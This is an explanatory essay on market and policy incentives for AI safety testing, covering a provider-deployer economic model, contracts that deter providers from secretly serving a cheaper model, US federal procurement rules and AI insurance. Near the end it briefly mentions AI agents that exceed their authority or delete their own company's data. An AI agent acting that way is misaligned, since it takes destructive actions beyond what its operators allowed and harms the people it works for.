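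*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing deployers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Each deployer decides how much to train the model further on its own data, and the deployers then compete for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the deployers money through fines or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly.

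In the model, a deployer's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the deployer's own safety data and n is the provider's. ρ is below 1 because general data suits each product less well. More data reduces the accident costs b, at a speed set by β, but never the remaining cost a.

A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Suppose two deployers sell similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and make a million sales each. By Tsoy's formulas, a deployer that cuts its accident costs by one cent per sale gains about $11,900. Its rival loses about $4,800, so the industry gains only $7,100. Because the deployer ignores its rival's loss, it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

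The table shows the final amount of safety data behind each product when β is 1, scaled so that the amount the two deployers choose themselves equals 100.

| | Two deployers | Five deployers |
|---|---|---|
| What deployers choose | 100 | 80 |
| Best for industry profit | 77 | 42 |
| Best for profit and customers' gains from the product | 107 | 73 |

When there are five deployers, each invests less than when there are two, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. But each still invests almost twice as much as would be best for the industry. The last row leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy finds that counting that harm usually raises the ideal level of safety, but can lower it if training prevents few accidents, because lower costs also lead to more sales and therefore more accidents.

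Tsoy assumes that a deployer's safety work helps only that deployer. This is true when a company trains a chatbot on its own booking rules, but not when one test could benefit every travel agency that uses the same model. Deployers may therefore spend too much on their own products and too little on finding faults in the model they share.

### The provider's share

The provider's safety training helps all the deployers, but the provider has to pay for it before negotiating their fees. Suppose $1 million of training would save five deployers $300,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. If the provider can recover only half of that through higher fees, it would lose $250,000, so it won't do the training. The deployers would gain by jointly offering more, but each negotiates alone. Vaccine makers faced a similar hold-up problem when they had to build factories before agreeing on a price.

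In Tsoy's model, if the provider does less safety training, the deployers make up the whole difference, as long as they do some training of their own. The products end up just as safe, but several companies pay for work the provider could have done once. The products become less safe only if the deployers were relying entirely on the provider. In reality, a deployer may be unable to correct a fault deep inside another company's AI model.

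Tsoy also works out how different policies would affect each party.

| Policy | Provider | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for deployers' products | Invests as much as before or more | Invest more if the minimum is above what they would choose; may give up AI if it is too strict |
| Minimum safety training by the provider | Invests more; may leave the market if the rule is too strict | Do less training of their own, but their products don't become less safe |
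| Higher fines on deployers for accidents | Earns less; invests more if deployers do no training themselves | Invest more and earn less |
| Subsidy for safety training | A subsidy here works best if deployers do no training | A subsidy here works best if they already do some |
| Moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider | Charges higher fees | Pay the higher fees; safety stays the same |

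A minimum safety standard for the provider makes products safer only if it exceeds the level of safety the deployers would have reached anyway. Giving the provider new liability, rather than shifting some of the deployers' liability to it, raises investment if training can prevent most accidents. If training can't, the new liability mainly reduces profits and may also reduce investment.

In an earlier model with one provider and one deployer, Laufer and colleagues found that weak regulation could make AI less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy's results depend on perfect enforcement and apply to frequent, minor errors that more data reliably reduces, not to catastrophes.

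### Paying by the month, by use or by result

When a provider charges per token, each sale costs the deployer more, so the deployer sells less and uses the AI model less. A flat subscription avoids this. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider earns more from subscriptions and so invests more in safety. But the provider in that analysis can't secretly switch to a cheaper AI model, and in Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's account that shortcut makes flat fees risky.

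Ordinary performance pay can fail to solve this problem because customers can usually leave whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how this can happen, using benchmark data on two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 per cent of a set of programming tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 per cent at less than a third of the cost.

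Suppose each attempt costs the provider $1 with the cheaper model and $3.36 with the stronger one. If the customer pays for each success but leaves after the first success, the provider earns one payment with either model. It uses the cheaper model because reaching that success costs $2 on average, compared with $5.51 for the stronger one. If the customer instead pays only for a perfect record and leaves after the first failure, the provider never earns anything and again uses the cheaper model.

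Velasevic and colleagues propose that a customer who leaves should pay the provider a fixed sum if the results so far are at least as likely to have come from the stronger model as from the cheaper one. For these two models, that means a success rate of at least about 55.5 per cent. The table shows how often the provider would qualify for the payment.

| Tasks before the customer leaves | With the stronger model | With the cheaper model |
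|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 38% |
| 100 | 87% | 14% |

After 10 tasks, a provider that uses the cheaper model has saved $23.60 and lowered its chance of being paid by 28 percentage points. Enforcing quality through short trials is therefore expensive, because the payment must be at least $84 to make cheating unprofitable, while the honest work costs only $33.60.

The rule can also deny payment to an honest provider, which would happen a third of the time after 10 tasks. A customer can reduce this risk by setting a more lenient threshold, but must then offer a larger payment. A customer who doesn't know how the models perform can ask the provider to promise a minimum average score, then track the evidence that the provider is falling short. A provider that keeps its promise would have at most an agreed chance, such as 5 per cent, of losing the payment, no matter when the customer leaves.

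These contracts help customers detect poor service that shows up often in their scores, but rare harms are much harder to detect. Suppose the stronger model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 tasks and the cheaper one makes it once in 10,000. After 1,000 tasks, the customer would have a 99 per cent chance of having seen no such error with the stronger model and a 90 per cent chance with the cheaper one. If the cheaper model saved the provider $1 a task, or $1,000 in total, the payment at stake would have to be about $11,700 to remove the incentive to use it. The contract also wouldn't protect against harms that the customer doesn't score or faults that both models share.

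Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge that the customer needs enough bargaining power to set these terms. Many deployers don't have it. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells software to the government but has to accept its AI provider's standard click-through terms.

### Public buyers

The US government buys enough to set its own terms. OMB, the White House budget office, required federal agencies to follow minimum safety practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that could significantly affect the public. The practices include testing a system before using it and monitoring it afterwards. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make each system comply or stop using it.

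FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the requirements. It reported that some had met them, including NASA and the Labor Department. Others hadn't finished or had reclassified some of their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025 but varied widely in how many they disclosed as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The rule gives agencies a reason to label a use differently if doing so lets them avoid the tests.

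Rules for companies that sell AI to the government are newer. In December 2025 OMB told agencies to require information from vendors about how they build, train and modify their models. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the aim was to keep out "ideological biases". The same information could also help a buyer decide what to test.

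The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then wrote a standard contract clause for language models. Its March 2026 draft would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. This could have overridden safety limits. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft dropped a related demand for a licence to use the AI for any lawful government purpose. A large buyer can therefore also push vendors towards weaker safeguards.

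The GSA's final clause for AI contracts took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* says the government may run its own automated safety tests and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. They must also report security incidents within 72 hours and let officials see a summary of the steps an AI agent takes, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Neither account mentions a duty to test the model before selling it.

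The right to test does little for an agency that lacks people who can do the testing. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that they had limited access to experts who could judge vendors' AI systems (Collins, 2026, *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*). There appears to be no published evidence that these rules have made testing more thorough. Results from the April deadline show only that some agencies completed the required steps, and the GSA clause is too new to judge.

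### Insurers

An insurer that pays for a deployer's accidents has a reason to want careful testing. Suppose a $20,000 test would cut a deployer's average losses from $60,000 a year to $30,000. An uninsured deployer would pay for the test, but one with full cover at a fixed premium wouldn't, because all the savings would go to the insurer. If the insurer took $25,000 off the premium of deployers that did the test, both would gain.

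This works only if the insurer knows how much the test reduces losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers could act as gatekeepers by requiring audits and minimum standards. *Operational Agency* (2026) also predicts that insurers will audit AI systems, but notes that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security measures reduce risk, despite increasingly detailed questionnaires.

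At least one insurer tests AI models as a condition of covering them. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, looks for vulnerabilities and checks whether the client manages risk to international standards. Armilla refuses to cover medical diagnosis and mental health applications. The companies that apply to it may already be unusually careful, so the condition may not make them test more.

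A deployer could also pass the insurer's tests with one model and then use a cheaper one. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) designs penalties that would make reporting the true model at least as profitable as misreporting it. Chen also warns insurers not to assume that an agent's malformed commands are safe just because they never run. If the insurer charges only for risky actions that succeed, an unreliable agent may cost less to insure than a reliable one. Chen suggests charging a fee for each failed command instead. Even with both remedies, the insured agent could still cause accidents.

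Many general insurers are withdrawing cover for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). Interest in such exclusions was still growing in August (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Some cyber insurers have instead added AI to their policies, but *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It might pay nothing if a company's own agent deletes its data, because insurers usually write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss. The insurer Cowbell plans to cover agents that exceed their authority, but the policy won't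 be available until January 2027 (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

Losing insurance cover for AI could encourage a company to test carefully, since it would then bear its own losses, but only if it knows the cover is gone. Most companies don't know, according to Erin Kenneally, cited in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally has a commercial interest in saying so, because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. A small company may also have little to lose. If it owns $1 million and its chatbot could do $10 million of damage, it has a financial reason to guard against only the first million.

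There appears to be no published evidence that having or losing insurance has changed how much deployers test. In principle, an insurer that covered all five travel agencies could solve their problem, because it would save $150,000 by paying for the $50,000 test that none of them would buy alone. But insurers fear faults in shared models most, because one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers exclude failures that affect many customers at the same time, which removes their financial reason to look for such faults.
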